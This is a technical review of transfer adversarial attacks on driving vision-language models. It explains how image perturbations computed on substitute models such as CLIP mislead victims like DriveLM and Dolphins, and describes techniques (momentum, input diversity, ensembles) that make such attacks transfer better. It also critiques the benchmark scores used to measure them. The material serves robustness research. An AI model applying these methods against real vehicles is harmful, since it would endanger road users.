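# Transfer attacks between driving vision-language models: perturbations made on one model and tested on another

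## Driving models that answer questions, and what a transfer attack assumes

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. Since 2023, researchers have adapted VLMs to driving. A driving VLM receives images from a car's cameras and a question such as "Is it safe to go straight?", and it returns a written answer, a proposed manoeuvre or, in some designs, a path for the car to follow. *DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for building one: training on web-scale data might help a car cope with situations missing from its driving data, and a system that uses language can explain itself to people, which European rules on explainability require.

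Like other image networks, driving VLMs are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. These are small, deliberately computed changes to an image that can turn a right answer into a wrong one, even though a person would see the same street. Computing one directly requires access to the inner workings of the model under attack. A transfer attack avoids this requirement by computing the perturbation on a model the attacker holds, the substitute, and then trying the altered image on a different model, the victim.

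### From camera frame to answer

Suppose the car is approaching a red light and the question is "Is it safe to go straight?" Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, write the route from picture to answer as two formulas. In simplified notation:

tokens = L( V(frames), T(question) )

answer = P(tokens)

The vision encoder, V, turns the camera frames into vectors, lists of numbers that summarise what the picture shows. Developers either start from an encoder already trained on a large image collection or train one separately on perception tasks. A common ready-made choice is CLIP, a public model trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. The tokenizer, T, splits the question into word pieces.

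The model then combines the two streams, a step called fusion. *Dolphins* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2023) uses a module called a perceiver resampler to compress the vectors of a whole video clip into a small, fixed number of vectors, then feeds these into the language model through extra layers (gated cross-attention). A simpler design uses a small network to convert image vectors into the format of word vectors, so that the image enters the language model as if it were more text.

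The language model L produces its output piece by piece. To answer a question, the post-processing step P decodes the pieces into a sentence such as "No, the light is red." For a control task, an adapter turns the pieces into waypoints, from which the system derives brake, throttle and steering commands.

DriveLM adds a chain of questions, which Sima and colleagues order from perception (what is ahead?) through prediction (what will it do?) to planning (which actions are safe?). The model's answer to one question goes into the prompt for the next under the label "Context:". At the end the model picks one of five speed classes and one of five steering classes, and then a trajectory. A misread traffic light can therefore affect the later answers and the manoeuvre. It is less clear how strongly the later steps depend on the earlier ones, because on real driving scenes the model chose the right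 behaviour in 61% of cases without any such context and in 57% with all of it.

The attack perturbs the input frames and leaves the question unchanged. The language model receives the scene only as vectors from the encoder, so when those vectors change, every later step in effect processes a different scene.

### The models under attack

The attack studies used a small pool of research models as victims. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, and Wang and colleagues both attacked DriveLM, Dolphins and LMDrive. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, attacked Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. In the table, nuScenes and BDD-X are collections of real driving recordings, CARLA is a driving simulator, and a dash marks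 a detail that the named studies do not report.

| Model | Vision encoder | Language model | Fusion | Camera input | Driving data | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, main baseline | the one inside BLIP-2 | Flan-T5-XL | as in BLIP-2 | one front image | nuScenes, CARLA | Sima and colleagues |
| DriveLM, second variant | the one inside LLaMA-Adapter V2 | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | as in LLaMA-Adapter V2 | one or several frames | nuScenes | Sima and colleagues |
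| Dolphins | CLIP ViT-L/14 | MPT-7B | resampler, gated cross-attention | video | BDD-X | Ma and colleagues; Fernandez and colleagues for the exact versions |
| LMDrive | – | LLaMA-based | – | single images | CARLA (test routes) | Wang and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
| OmniDrive | EVA-02-L | LLaMA2-7B | small projection network | one forward camera (in the test) | CARLA (test scenes) | Fernandez and colleagues |
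| LeapVAD | Qwen-VL-7B | Qwen1.5-1.8B and GPT-4 | "explicit attention" | one forward camera (in the test) | CARLA (test scenes) | Fernandez and colleagues |

DriveLM needs two rows because the name covers more than one model. The main baseline of Sima and colleagues is BLIP-2, a general VLM whose language model is unrelated to LLaMA. An appendix adds a variant built on LLaMA-Adapter V2, which performed about as well. Wang and colleagues probably attacked the appendix variant, since they describe their victim as "LLaMA-based". But neither they nor Zhang and colleagues give a checkpoint when describing the target. Anyone who wants to repeat these tests first has to establish which variant was used, because the two may have different vision encoders.

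LMDrive steers a simulated car in closed loop, meaning that each output changes what the camera captures next, whereas DriveLM and Dolphins mostly answer questions about recorded scenes (open loop). In the LeapVAD row, Fernandez and colleagues list the encoder as Qwen-VL-7B, which is a complete VLM with its own image encoder, but elsewhere they count LeapVAD among the CLIP-based models. Both descriptions may be right, but the second matters to their explanation of which attacks transfer.

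These models are old by the field's standards. DriveLM and Dolphins date from December 2023 and LMDrive from 2024, and most of the language models used in the table's six rows date from 2022 or 2023. They were also far too slow for a moving car. Ma and colleagues measured 1.34 seconds per answer for Dolphins on a data-centre processor, and the DriveLM baseline processed 0.16 frames per second, or one frame about every six seconds. Sima and colleagues also reported that the baseline used a single low-resolution front view, lacked lidar and temporal information, and had not been tested in closed loop. LeapVAD, the newest design in the table, shows one way later models differ. It pairs a small language model with calls to GPT-4, so part of the reasoning happens on someone else's servers. A successful transfer to Dolphins is therefore evidence about a generation of research prototypes, and transfer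 to a 2026 driving model with a different encoder and training data would have to be tested separately.

### How large a change the attacker may make

Researchers limit the size of a perturbation with a budget, written ε (epsilon). On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a colour value x may become anything between x − ε and x + ε, and the same limit holds for every pixel. This is a bound in the ℓ∞ norm, which restricts the largest single change but not how many pixels change. Typically, the attacker takes many small steps, each in the direction that most worsens the substitute's output, and after each step brings any pixel that has left the permitted range back within it. Zhang and colleagues took 50 steps of 0.004, or about one brightness level, each. For a video, they applied the same perturbation to every frame.

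Like Wang and colleagues, they set ε to 0.1, which lets each colour channel of a pixel move up or down by about 25 of its 255 brightness steps. Work on image classifiers more commonly allows 8 or 16. Wang and colleagues call their noise imperceptible, but this is doubtful, because noise of 25 steps is often easy to see on smooth surfaces such as sky or road.

The difference comes from how the two groups chose 0.1. Zhang and colleagues tried six budgets from 0.01 to 0.4 and found that the damage levelled off at 0.1. Wang and colleagues tried six from 0.02 to 0.2 and saw the largest single gain between 0.08 and 0.1. Both groups chose a budget at which the attack worked well, and neither based the choice on a test of what people notice.

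The large budget does not explain the whole effect. Wang and colleagues also published a set of attacked images at four smaller budgets, made with a somewhat richer version of their method. On a combined scale for answer quality, DriveLM's score fell from 53.6 to 48.2 at 0.02, about five brightness levels, and was 47.0 at 0.08. Most of the loss had therefore occurred at 0.02, the smallest budget. Dolphins' score kept falling as the budget grew, from 44.9 on clean images to 40.5 at 0.02 and 35.6 at 0.08. Score losses therefore mean little without their budgets and can't be usefully compared between studies that used different ones.

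With a printed patch, the attacker may change colours by any amount, but only inside a small area such as a poster or a sign. The patch's size and position therefore limit the attack, instead of ε.

### What the attacker can reach

Attack studies differ most in how much access to the victim model they give the attacker. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's architecture, weights and gradients, and can compute how changing each pixel affects the answer. With query access, the attacker has none of these but can submit images and adjust them based on the model's answers. With transfer access only, the attacker develops the attack on substitute models and gets no feedback from the victim.

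The term "black-box" covers the last two, and authors use it loosely. Zhang and colleagues define it as access to inputs and outputs, yet their own black-box method carries a perturbation from one driving model to the other without using the victim's outputs. Wang and colleagues rule out queries from the start. In the attack by Fernandez and colleagues, the attacker queries open models offline to design a patch but does not query the passing car. Readers have to check which model received the queries in each case.

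The transfer-only case is worth testing because manufacturers typically do not disclose which model a vehicle runs, as Fernandez and colleagues point out, and different fleets often run different models. An outside tester, such as a regulator or an insurer, may also be like the attacker in having public models but no access to the supplier's weights. If perturbations carry over between models, keeping the model secret protects a vehicle less than its manufacturer might hope.

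Querying a car on the road is also hard, judging by arithmetic on published figures. The query method of Fernandez and colleagues tries 40 candidate patches in each round of improvement, which would take close to a minute at the speed of Dolphins. In their crosswalk scenario, the car travels at 30 km/h and the patch comes into view at about 30 metres. That leaves less than four seconds, enough for two or three answers from Dolphins. An attacker who buys or rents the same car, or finds an online interface to the same model, could send queries without this time limit. Fernandez and colleagues mention restricted interfaces of this kind as a source of information. Transfer-only access assumes that the attacker has done none of these things.

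Most of these experiments also implicitly assume that the attacker can alter the image the model receives. A perturbation spread over every pixel has to be added between the lens and the model, and Wang and colleagues suggest doing this with a device on the sensor or by breaking into the car's software. Someone who has broken into the software may have simpler ways to cause harm, so digital tests are easier to defend as a measure of how fragile the model is than as a prediction of real attacks.

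A transfer attack also assumes that the attacker knows how the question will be worded. Zhang and colleagues attacked DriveLM with full access to the model, using a standard method called projected gradient descent, and lowered its score by 14.1 points on the standard questions. Averaged over five wordings with the same meaning, the drop was only 1.7 points. Their own method, designed to withstand rewording, lowered the score by 17.0 points on the standard questions and 6.6 points across the five wordings. An attacker who has full access to the model may therefore achieve less than the term "white-box" implies if they don't know the wording.

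The term "black-box" may understate what the attacker knows, because many driving VLMs consist largely of public parts. Ma and colleagues kept the CLIP encoder in Dolphins frozen, so driving training did not change its downloaded weights. Sima and colleagues trained only 12.9 million of the DriveLM baseline's 3.96 billion parameters, about 0.3%. An attacker who correctly guesses the base model of such a system therefore has nearly all of its weights. The attack of Wang and colleagues uses CLIP as its substitute and Dolphins as one of its victims. If the two CLIP versions match, the attacker had white-box access to the victim's vision encoder and lacked only the parts that process its output. Shared encoders may well make transfer easier, so a test of this kind is weak evidence that an attack would transfer to a model whose manufacturer trained its own encoder on fleet recordings.

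A test report should therefore state which parts the substitute and victim models share, including the encoder version, because "unknown model" can mean that the attacker knows nothing about the victim, or that they have its encoder and just don't know the model's name.

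## Theory: why a perturbation made on one model can mislead another

A perturbation made on one model that also misleads another must exploit something the two models have in common. Researchers have looked for it mainly in image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. Their explanations build on how an attacker computes a perturbation.

### Computing the perturbation

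To train a network, a developer computes a loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct one, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss. To decide how to change each pixel, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which has one entry for every colour value in the image. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

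Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They treated the loss near the original image as a straight-line function of the pixels. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the best move under that assumption is to change every pixel by the full ε, up where its gradient entry is positive and down where it is negative:

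perturbation = ε · sign(gradient)

A perturbation the size of the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this using a model whose output is a weighted sum of n inputs. If the weights have an average size of m, raising each input with a positive weight by ε and lowering each input with a negative weight by ε shifts the sum by ε · m · n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so changes too small to see can add up to a large shift. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum far less because its contributions mostly cancel out.

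Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it in roughly this form:

next image = Π( current image + α · sign(gradient at the current image) )

Here α is the step size and Π the projection back into the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images. The final losses were almost the same every time, but the perturbations lay far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees to each other. An attacker can therefore find many different perturbations of about equal strength on a substitute, but can't tell from its loss which of them will work on another model.

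### Attacking the answer or the encoder

When the substitute is a complete driving VLM, the obvious loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, such as "No, the light is red", given the image and the question. The gradient passes back from the answer through the language model and the vision encoder to the pixels. The resulting perturbation is fitted to one question, which may be why Zhang and colleagues found that rewording the questions removed most of the effect of a standard attack.

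An attacker can also work on a vision encoder V alone, choosing a perturbation δ that makes the distance between V(x + δ) and V(x) as large as possible, where x is the image. The distance and its gradient are both zero at the original image, so the attacker has to start from a slightly randomised copy. With CLIP, which also encodes text, the attacker can instead move the image's vector away from that of a fitting caption, such as "a red traffic light", or towards that of a false one. Neither method requires a driving model or a guess at the question.

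A perturbation aimed at the substitute's image encoder must carry over to the victim in two steps. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which uses a public model such as CLIP as the substitute and sends the victim no queries, states that the perturbation must also alter the output of the victim's encoder, even if that encoder cuts images into patches of a different size or learned from different data. The altered output must then change the victim's answer. Because the output describes much more of the scene than any one question needs, a large shift could change what the model would have answered about the trees but leave its answer about the traffic light intact. A perturbation aimed at the answer avoids such irrelevant changes, but it depends on a language model that the victim may not share.

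### The first-order account

For a small perturbation δ, the victim's loss rises by about δ · g_v, where g_v is the victim's gradient and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. An FGSM perturbation from the substitute equals ε · sign(g_s), where g_s is the substitute's gradient. Putting the two together gives

rise in the victim's loss ≈ ε · ( g_v · sign(g_s) )

Take an image with four pixels and a budget of 0.1:

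| Pixel | Substitute's gradient | Step | Victim's gradient | Effect on the victim's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.3 | +0.03 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.01 |
| 3 | 0.1 | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.4 | +0.1 | 0.2 | +0.02 |
| Total | | | | +0.02 |

With the victim's own gradient, the attacker would have had all four signs right and raised the victim's loss by 0.1 × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.10. The transferred step raises it by only a fifth as much. Three of its four signs are correct, but the wrong one is on the pixel that most affects the victim's loss. That pixel has little effect on the substitute's loss. If the attacker had left it unchanged, the substitute's loss would have risen by 0.11 instead of 0.12, and the victim's by 0.06 instead of 0.02.

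When the two models swap roles, a step computed on the second model raises the first model's loss by 0.10, out of a possible 0.12. The transfer rate is therefore 83% in this direction and 20% in the other, both relative to the best step against the victim. Because the rates can differ this much, a test in one direction can't replace a test in the other.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gives the general form of this account. When the budget limits the overall length of the perturbation (the ℓ2 norm) instead of the largest change to a pixel, the transferred rise divided by the best possible rise is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the four-pixel example it is 0.57, but the signed step achieved only 20% of the best possible rise, so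 the cosine is only a rough guide to attacks with a per-pixel budget.

Their analysis adds two other influences. The first is the size of the victim's gradient, which limits the damage whichever substitute the attacker uses. A fragile victim can therefore make a poor substitute look good, so a tester needs a white-box result on the victim to tell whether an attack transferred because the victim is fragile or because the two models are similar. The second is how much the substitute's loss changes after retraining on a fresh sample of the same kind of data. If the loss changes a lot, a perturbation that exploits the substitute's details may not work even on the retrained copy.

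Demontis and colleagues tested this on classifiers that told handwritten eights from nines. They trained a smoother and a more complex version of several kinds of model, using 5,900 images for the substitutes and a separate 5,900 for the victims. Attacks transferred better, relative to a white-box attack, between models whose gradients were better aligned. The smoother versions were harder to fool as victims and, on average, worked better as substitutes, even when trained on only 20% of the substitute images. Experiments on Android malware led to the same main conclusions. But the comparison between smoother and more complex versions only holds within one kind of model, and these models were tiny by today's standards, so the results don't establish that a small vision encoder makes a better substitute than a large one.

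These results are correlations. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) comes closer to showing a cause because it controlled gradient alignment directly. It trained eight pairs of small digit classifiers to have parallel gradients and eight pairs to have perpendicular ones. Transferred attacks had a median success rate of about 92% for the parallel pairs and about 17% for the perpendicular pairs.

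### Transfer between models with nearly perpendicular gradients

One early finding is hard to reconcile with this account. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) suggested that the gradients of its image classifiers were perpendicular. Yet perturbations computed on four of its five models transferred almost perfectly to the fifth when any wrong label counted as success. If transfer depended only on gradient alignment at the original image, these perturbations should not have transferred.

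The large number of pixels may partly explain why perturbations transfer. Suppose all gradient entries have the same size and the signs of two models' gradients agree on 55% of them. The gradients are then almost perpendicular, at an angle of 84 degrees, but the transferred step still achieves 10% of the white-box rise in loss. If the signs were random, the typical figure for 150,528 input values would be about 0.3%. If the white-box attack is much stronger than necessary, a tenth of its effect may be enough to change the output.

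The path an attack takes probably explains the rest of why it transfers. An attack with many steps depends on the gradients at every image along the way, and the two models' gradients may agree better at those images than at the starting image.

### Why models trained separately agree

Alignment measures agreement but does not show its cause. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) look for the cause in the training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, and consider a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, so the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation for every image. A non-robust feature is useful on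 clean images but not robustly useful.

For example, a faint texture may often accompany one class. People don't notice it, but training for accuracy rewards a network for using it. Two networks trained on similar pictures are likely to learn many of the same textures, and a perturbation that alters these will mislead both.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea with a training set in which every picture looks mislabelled. They perturbed each picture until a standard classifier assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it classified 43.7% correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The perturbations must have contained patterns that are associated with the newly assigned classes in ordinary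 photographs, since the visible content of the training pictures matched other classes.

To link this to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues made such a set with ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, and trained five architectures on it. The architectures that learned most from the set were also the ones that, when trained normally, were fooled most often by ResNet-50's perturbations. Five architectures are few, but the researchers also cite a supporting experiment by Nakkiran, who designed perturbations not to transfer and found them useless as training material. They accept that adversarial vulnerability can have other causes.

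*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. In road scenes, if the fragile signal for a red light is tied to the visible pattern of a red light rather than to an unrelated texture, any encoder good enough to recognise red lights may share part of the weakness.

### How much room the models share

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how many perpendicular perturbations fool one model and how many of those also fool a second. If fooling a model takes only a fraction α of the effect of a step along the gradient, up to 1/α² perpendicular directions can fool it, or up to 25 when α is one fifth.

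On one simple digit classifier, they found an average of 44 such directions, of which 25 also fooled a second classifier. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the first in 99% of cases and the second in 89%. With convolutional networks, which are designed for images, they found only 15 directions on the first network, and only about 2 of those also fooled the second. Random mixtures still fooled the second network in 63% of cases. The extra directions also seem to be weaker. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) found that the distance to the point where a label changes grows with each dimension added to the set of directions, and grows fastest over the first few.

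Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between two models' decision boundaries, the surfaces where their labels change. In the direction of the attack, the first digit network changed its label after an average distance of 1.64. The second network's boundary was only about 0.32 from that point, or 0.63 if the network was trained on adversarial examples as a defence. The attack allowed a length of 5, more than enough to cross both boundaries. A perturbation that goes well past the first model's boundary is therefore more likely to transfer than one that only just crosses it. The driving studies' budget of 0.1 is large enough to let attackers overshoot in this way.

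The data alone can provide an attack direction. Tramèr and colleagues took the difference between the average handwritten 3 and the average 7, then shifted each digit along it towards the other class, without using a substitute model. This reduced a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%.

But shared training data do not guarantee transfer. In another experiment, they changed two pixels at the centre of every digit, so that the two had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. The quadratic model used this clue, but a linear model can't, because the clue depends on the product of the pixels. On the original digits, more than 60% of attacks had transferred between the two kinds of model. On the altered digits, each model was still easy to fool, but the perturbations that fooled one did not work on the other. Both had learned from the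 same images, but their architectures determined which clues they used.

### Overfitting to the substitute

A perturbation can fit its substitute too closely, just as a model can overfit its training examples. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) treats making the perturbation as training, the substitutes as the training data, and transfer to a new model as generalisation. A long PGD run may exploit fine irregularities in the substitute's loss that other models lack. Pixel 3 in the worked example is a small case of this, since the attacker gained 0.01 from it on the substitute but lost 0.04 on the victim.

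One remedy is momentum, where the attacker follows a running sum of past gradients, weighting older ones less, instead of the latest gradient alone. Gradient entries that keep the same sign at every step build up in the sum, while those that keep changing sign cancel out. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), momentum eases the trade-off between an attack's strength on the substitute model and its transfer to other models. The method won both of the competition's attack tracks, one for causing any wrong label and the other for causing a particular one.

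*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) varies the image instead. At each step, with probability p, the attacker randomly resizes the image and pads its edges before computing the gradient, so the perturbation doesn't depend on the exact position of every pixel. Compared with the ordinary iterative attack (p = 0), which overfits to the substitute model, applying this change at every step (p = 1) tends to give much higher success on unseen models but lower success on the substitute. An attack can therefore transfer well despite a weaker white-box result. The technique may be particularly suited to driving VLMs, because their encoders often expect images of different sizes.

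A third approach is to use several substitutes together, for example by averaging their losses. Suppose the attacker in the worked example adds a second substitute with the gradient (0.4, −0.1, −0.3, 0.1). The average gradient is (0.45, −0.15, −0.1, 0.25). The sign for pixel 3 is now correct, and the victim's loss rises by the full 0.10. These numbers were chosen to illustrate the benefit, and a second substitute could also flip a sign that was correct.

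In *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue that averaging can also lead the attack to a poor solution when the substitutes' gradients differ greatly, and they designed a method to reduce these differences. *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023) adjusts how the attack combines gradients from convolutional networks and vision transformers, the architecture inside many CLIP models.

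Yet adding substitutes does little to improve transfer if they are too similar. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) computed perturbations on one, three, five or seven classifiers with the same architecture and training data, differing only in their random starting weights. Using more classifiers did not noticeably improve transfer. This fits the comparison with training, since seven near-copies of one example are hardly more informative than one. Combining several closely related versions of CLIP may likewise help an attacker little.

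### Large perturbations and discrete answers

The first-order account assumes that the loss is roughly linear between the original image and the perturbed one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by tracing networks' behaviour along a line through the image. The original and the FGSM image lay in different linear regions, and the network crossed between regions more often in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The authors conclude that this refutes the basic assumption of the linear explanation. Mądry and colleagues found that successful perturbations aligned less and less with the original gradient as the perturbation budget grew. Some pointed against it, where the first-order formula predicts that the loss will fall.

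This problem clearly applies to the driving studies. The steps in the attack by Zhang and colleagues add up to twice the budget, so the perturbation may be at the edge of the permitted range for much of the PGD run. The formula is more defensible for a single small step than for the finished perturbation. Adding up the effects of many small steps, using the victim's gradient at each one, gives a better account, but the tester needs access to the victim.

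An attack computed on a substitute can do more damage than a direct attack on the victim, so a transfer rate above 100% is not necessarily a mistake. Demontis and colleagues saw this in some experiments where the attacker tampered with training data, and they note that earlier work had seen it with perturbed inputs. They attribute it to the substitute's smoother loss, which can help the attacker find a better solution than the victim's own irregular loss does.

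Text answers also make transfer harder to measure, because a perturbation can raise the loss without changing which answer is most likely. Suppose a driving VLM gives "No" a probability of 0.9 and a perturbation lowers it to 0.6. The loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but "No" is still the most likely answer. A slightly stronger perturbation could change the answer to "Yes". A perturbation that transfers only partly may therefore seem to have no effect until a small increase in the budget changes many answers. Changes in wording can also overstate the effect. Because the model generates text one token at a time, a minor change near the beginning can alter the rest of the sentence without changing its meaning.

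### When attacks on internal vectors do not carry over

Gupta and colleagues set out to explain why perturbations transfer between image classifiers, while two earlier studies had failed to transfer images designed to make VLMs produce forbidden text. They distinguish attacks on the input, which both models receive, from attacks that directly edit a model's internal vectors.

The proof uses two models that always give the same output but represent the image differently. The first computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the internal vector and w is a list of weights. The second applies the same rotation to both the internal vector and the weights, so the rotations cancel out. Any change to the image x therefore has the same effect on both outputs. If the attacker instead adds a fixed change to the internal vector, the best choice against the first model points along w. The second model takes the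 dot product of that change with the rotated weights, so the effect is multiplied by the cosine of the angle between w and the rotated weights.

For a random rotation, this share is as likely to be negative as positive, and its typical size shrinks as the vectors gain dimensions. With 1,024 dimensions, it would be about 2.5%. Two models can therefore behave identically even if no attack on one model's internal vectors works on the other's.

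The classifier experiments followed the same pattern. Gupta and colleagues trained ten networks of identical design and looked for perturbations that would make a network classify images of one chosen class as another. Pixel perturbations worked about as well on new networks as on the original ones, or slightly less well. Perturbations of internal layers worked on the original networks but rarely on others. The occasional exceptions were at the first layer, where the networks may not yet differ much.

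The proof does not rule out transfer for a perturbation that aims to move CLIP's vector, because the perturbation still changes the pixels and the victim's encoder processes the altered image afresh. However, Gupta and colleagues argue that images act on the language model inside a VLM much like edits to its internal vectors. In every pair of VLMs they compared, the small network between encoder and language model had turned the same pictures into dissimilar vectors. A shift that represents "green light" in one language model may therefore represent nothing in particular in another.

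This is a greater obstacle for an attacker who wants a specific answer than for one who will accept any wrong answer, since the second only has to disturb the vectors. The failed attacks that Gupta and colleagues set out to explain sought specific answers, whereas in many driving tests any wrong answer counts as a success. The researchers also caution that real networks differ by more than a rotation, and that their measures of similarity have not been proven to predict transfer.

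Similar internal vectors did allow attacks to transfer in their experiments. Attacks on these vectors carried over between versions of one language model that they had fine-tuned on different data, where the vectors' average cosine similarity was above 0.9. Between independently developed language models, the average was below 0.05.

### Predictions for encoders and training data

In a driving VLM, the gradient combines the effect of the pixels on the encoder's vectors with the effect of those vectors on the answer. If two models use the same frozen encoder and prepare images the same way, a perturbation shifts the vectors identically in both, and only its effect on the language model's answer is uncertain. Transfer between such models should therefore be strong, especially for attacks that target the encoder. Fine-tuning the encoder should weaken transfer gradually, as its gradients move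 further from those of the original.

A shared language model should help transfer much less when the encoders differ, because the perturbation may not reach the language model in a form that can mislead it. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern for versions of LLaVA, an open general-purpose VLM. Transfer between separately trained encoders should fall in between, and should be greater if they learned from similar images and have similar architectures.

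Training data matters through the features the encoder learned from it. Dolphins keeps its CLIP encoder frozen, so CLIP's original training images should matter more than the choice of driving dataset. Driving data should matter more when a manufacturer trains an encoder from scratch on its own fleet's recordings. Against such an encoder, a substitute trained on public road scenes might work better than CLIP, and the results of Demontis and colleagues suggest it might not need a very large collection. Transfer should be weakest where the victim uses information the substitute never had, such as lidar or movement between frames, much as the quadratic model used a clue that the linear model could not.

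## How damage to driving answers is scored

Testing these predictions requires measuring how much worse a victim model's answers become. This is simple with an image classifier, because each label is either right or wrong. But a driving VLM may answer "Slow down, a cyclist is crossing" when the reference answer is "Brake for the bicycle", so the tester needs a rule for scoring such answers. DriveLM and Dolphins each come with one. Both Zhang et al. and Wang et al. report their attacks on the two models as changes in these scores.

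### The DriveLM score

The DriveLM score has four parts, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Accuracy is the share of correct answers to questions with a fixed answer, such as multiple choice. The judge score comes from ChatGPT, which compares the model's answer with the reference. Match measures whether the model located the right objects in the picture, and the language score measures how much of the reference's wording the answer shares. *Prune2Drive* (2025), which describes a method for making driving VLMs faster, combines them with these weights:

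final score = 0.4 × judge + 0.2 × accuracy + 0.2 × match + 0.2 × language

The weights reproduce all six totals in Zhang and colleagues' white-box results. For clean images, 0.4 × 66.60 + 0.2 × (71.43 + 31.73 + 46.39) gives the published total of 56.55. A tester should take the weights from the evaluation code and report them with the results, because neither paper is the official source for the scoring rules.

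Recomputing totals can also reveal errors. For an FGSM attack transferred from Dolphins to DriveLM, the printed parts add up to 52.74, but the printed total is 51.74. One of the figures must be a misprint, so the attack's effect is either 4.8 or 3.8 points, depending on which one is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also report a second total score, in which they say they reduced the weight of language. The printed numbers fit weights of 0.4 for the judge, 0.4 for match, 0.2 for accuracy and zero for language. Changing the weights can reverse a result. White-box FGSM lowered DriveLM's score by 0.5 points under the usual formula but raised it by 1.0 under the new one, because language was the only part that fell.

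Wang and colleagues use yet another formula, which adds a judge score for the questions that DriveLM normally scores by wording and then takes the unweighted average of all five parts. On clean images, the DriveLM model scores 53.6 by this formula and would score 59.2 with the usual weights. Their attack lowers the model's score by 7.2 points under their formula and 5.6 under the usual one.

The parts of the score are often more informative than the total. None of the eleven attacks in that comparison lowered DriveLM's accuracy, which was always either 70.00 or 71.43. If the test had 70 fixed-answer questions, the smallest number that fits both figures, they differ by one answer. The strongest attack lowered other parts of the score, most of all match, which fell from 38.3 to 19.6.

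*Prune2Drive* describes match as the average overlap between the predicted and true boxes around an object, meaning the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. But many DriveLM questions identify an object by a camera name and a single point in that camera's image, and a point has no area to overlap. Implementations may well differ, so a tester should check what the code compares.

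The language part combines three older measures from translation, summarisation and image captioning. BLEU counts how many of the answer's short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come between them. CIDEr also compares word sequences, but gives more weight to distinctive ones.

None of the three metrics measures meaning. Suppose the reference answer is "No, the light is red". The dangerous answer "No, the light is green" has four of the five words in the right order, so its ROUGE-L score is 0.80. The correct answer "You must stop because the signal shows red" shares only "the" and "red" with the reference, so it scores 0.31 if precision and recall count equally.

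Training for the benchmark makes this worse, because it can teach a model the phrasing of the reference answers as well as their content. OpenDriveLab's *Leaderboard* for the DriveLM challenge lists 978 submissions from 152 teams, and Li, Li and Lu (2024), in *Driving with InternVL*, describe winning by retraining every parameter of a general VLM on the competition data. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, found that DriveLM scored much higher on ROUGE-L than every general model they tested, but GPT-4o and the largest Qwen2-VL model did better than DriveLM under an LLM judge. They conclude that fine-tuning had mostly taught DriveLM the answer template. An attack that makes such a model depart from its template will lower its language score even if the model still understands the scene.

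### The Dolphins score

The Dolphins score is the unweighted average of six task scores. Four tasks cover weather, traffic, time and scene, and a fifth asks for a detailed description. One group labels the sixth task "open" and the other labels it "object". According to Wang and colleagues, each task's score combines accuracy, a language score and a GPT judge score.

Averaging six tasks can hide a large change. When Wang and colleagues transferred an FGSM attack to Dolphins, the overall score barely changed, from 44.9 to 44.5, but the weather score rose from 51.1 to 71.6 and the average of the other five fell by 4.5. When a perturbation raises a model's weather score, it is more likely to have pushed the model towards a default answer that happens to be correct than to have improved its perception.

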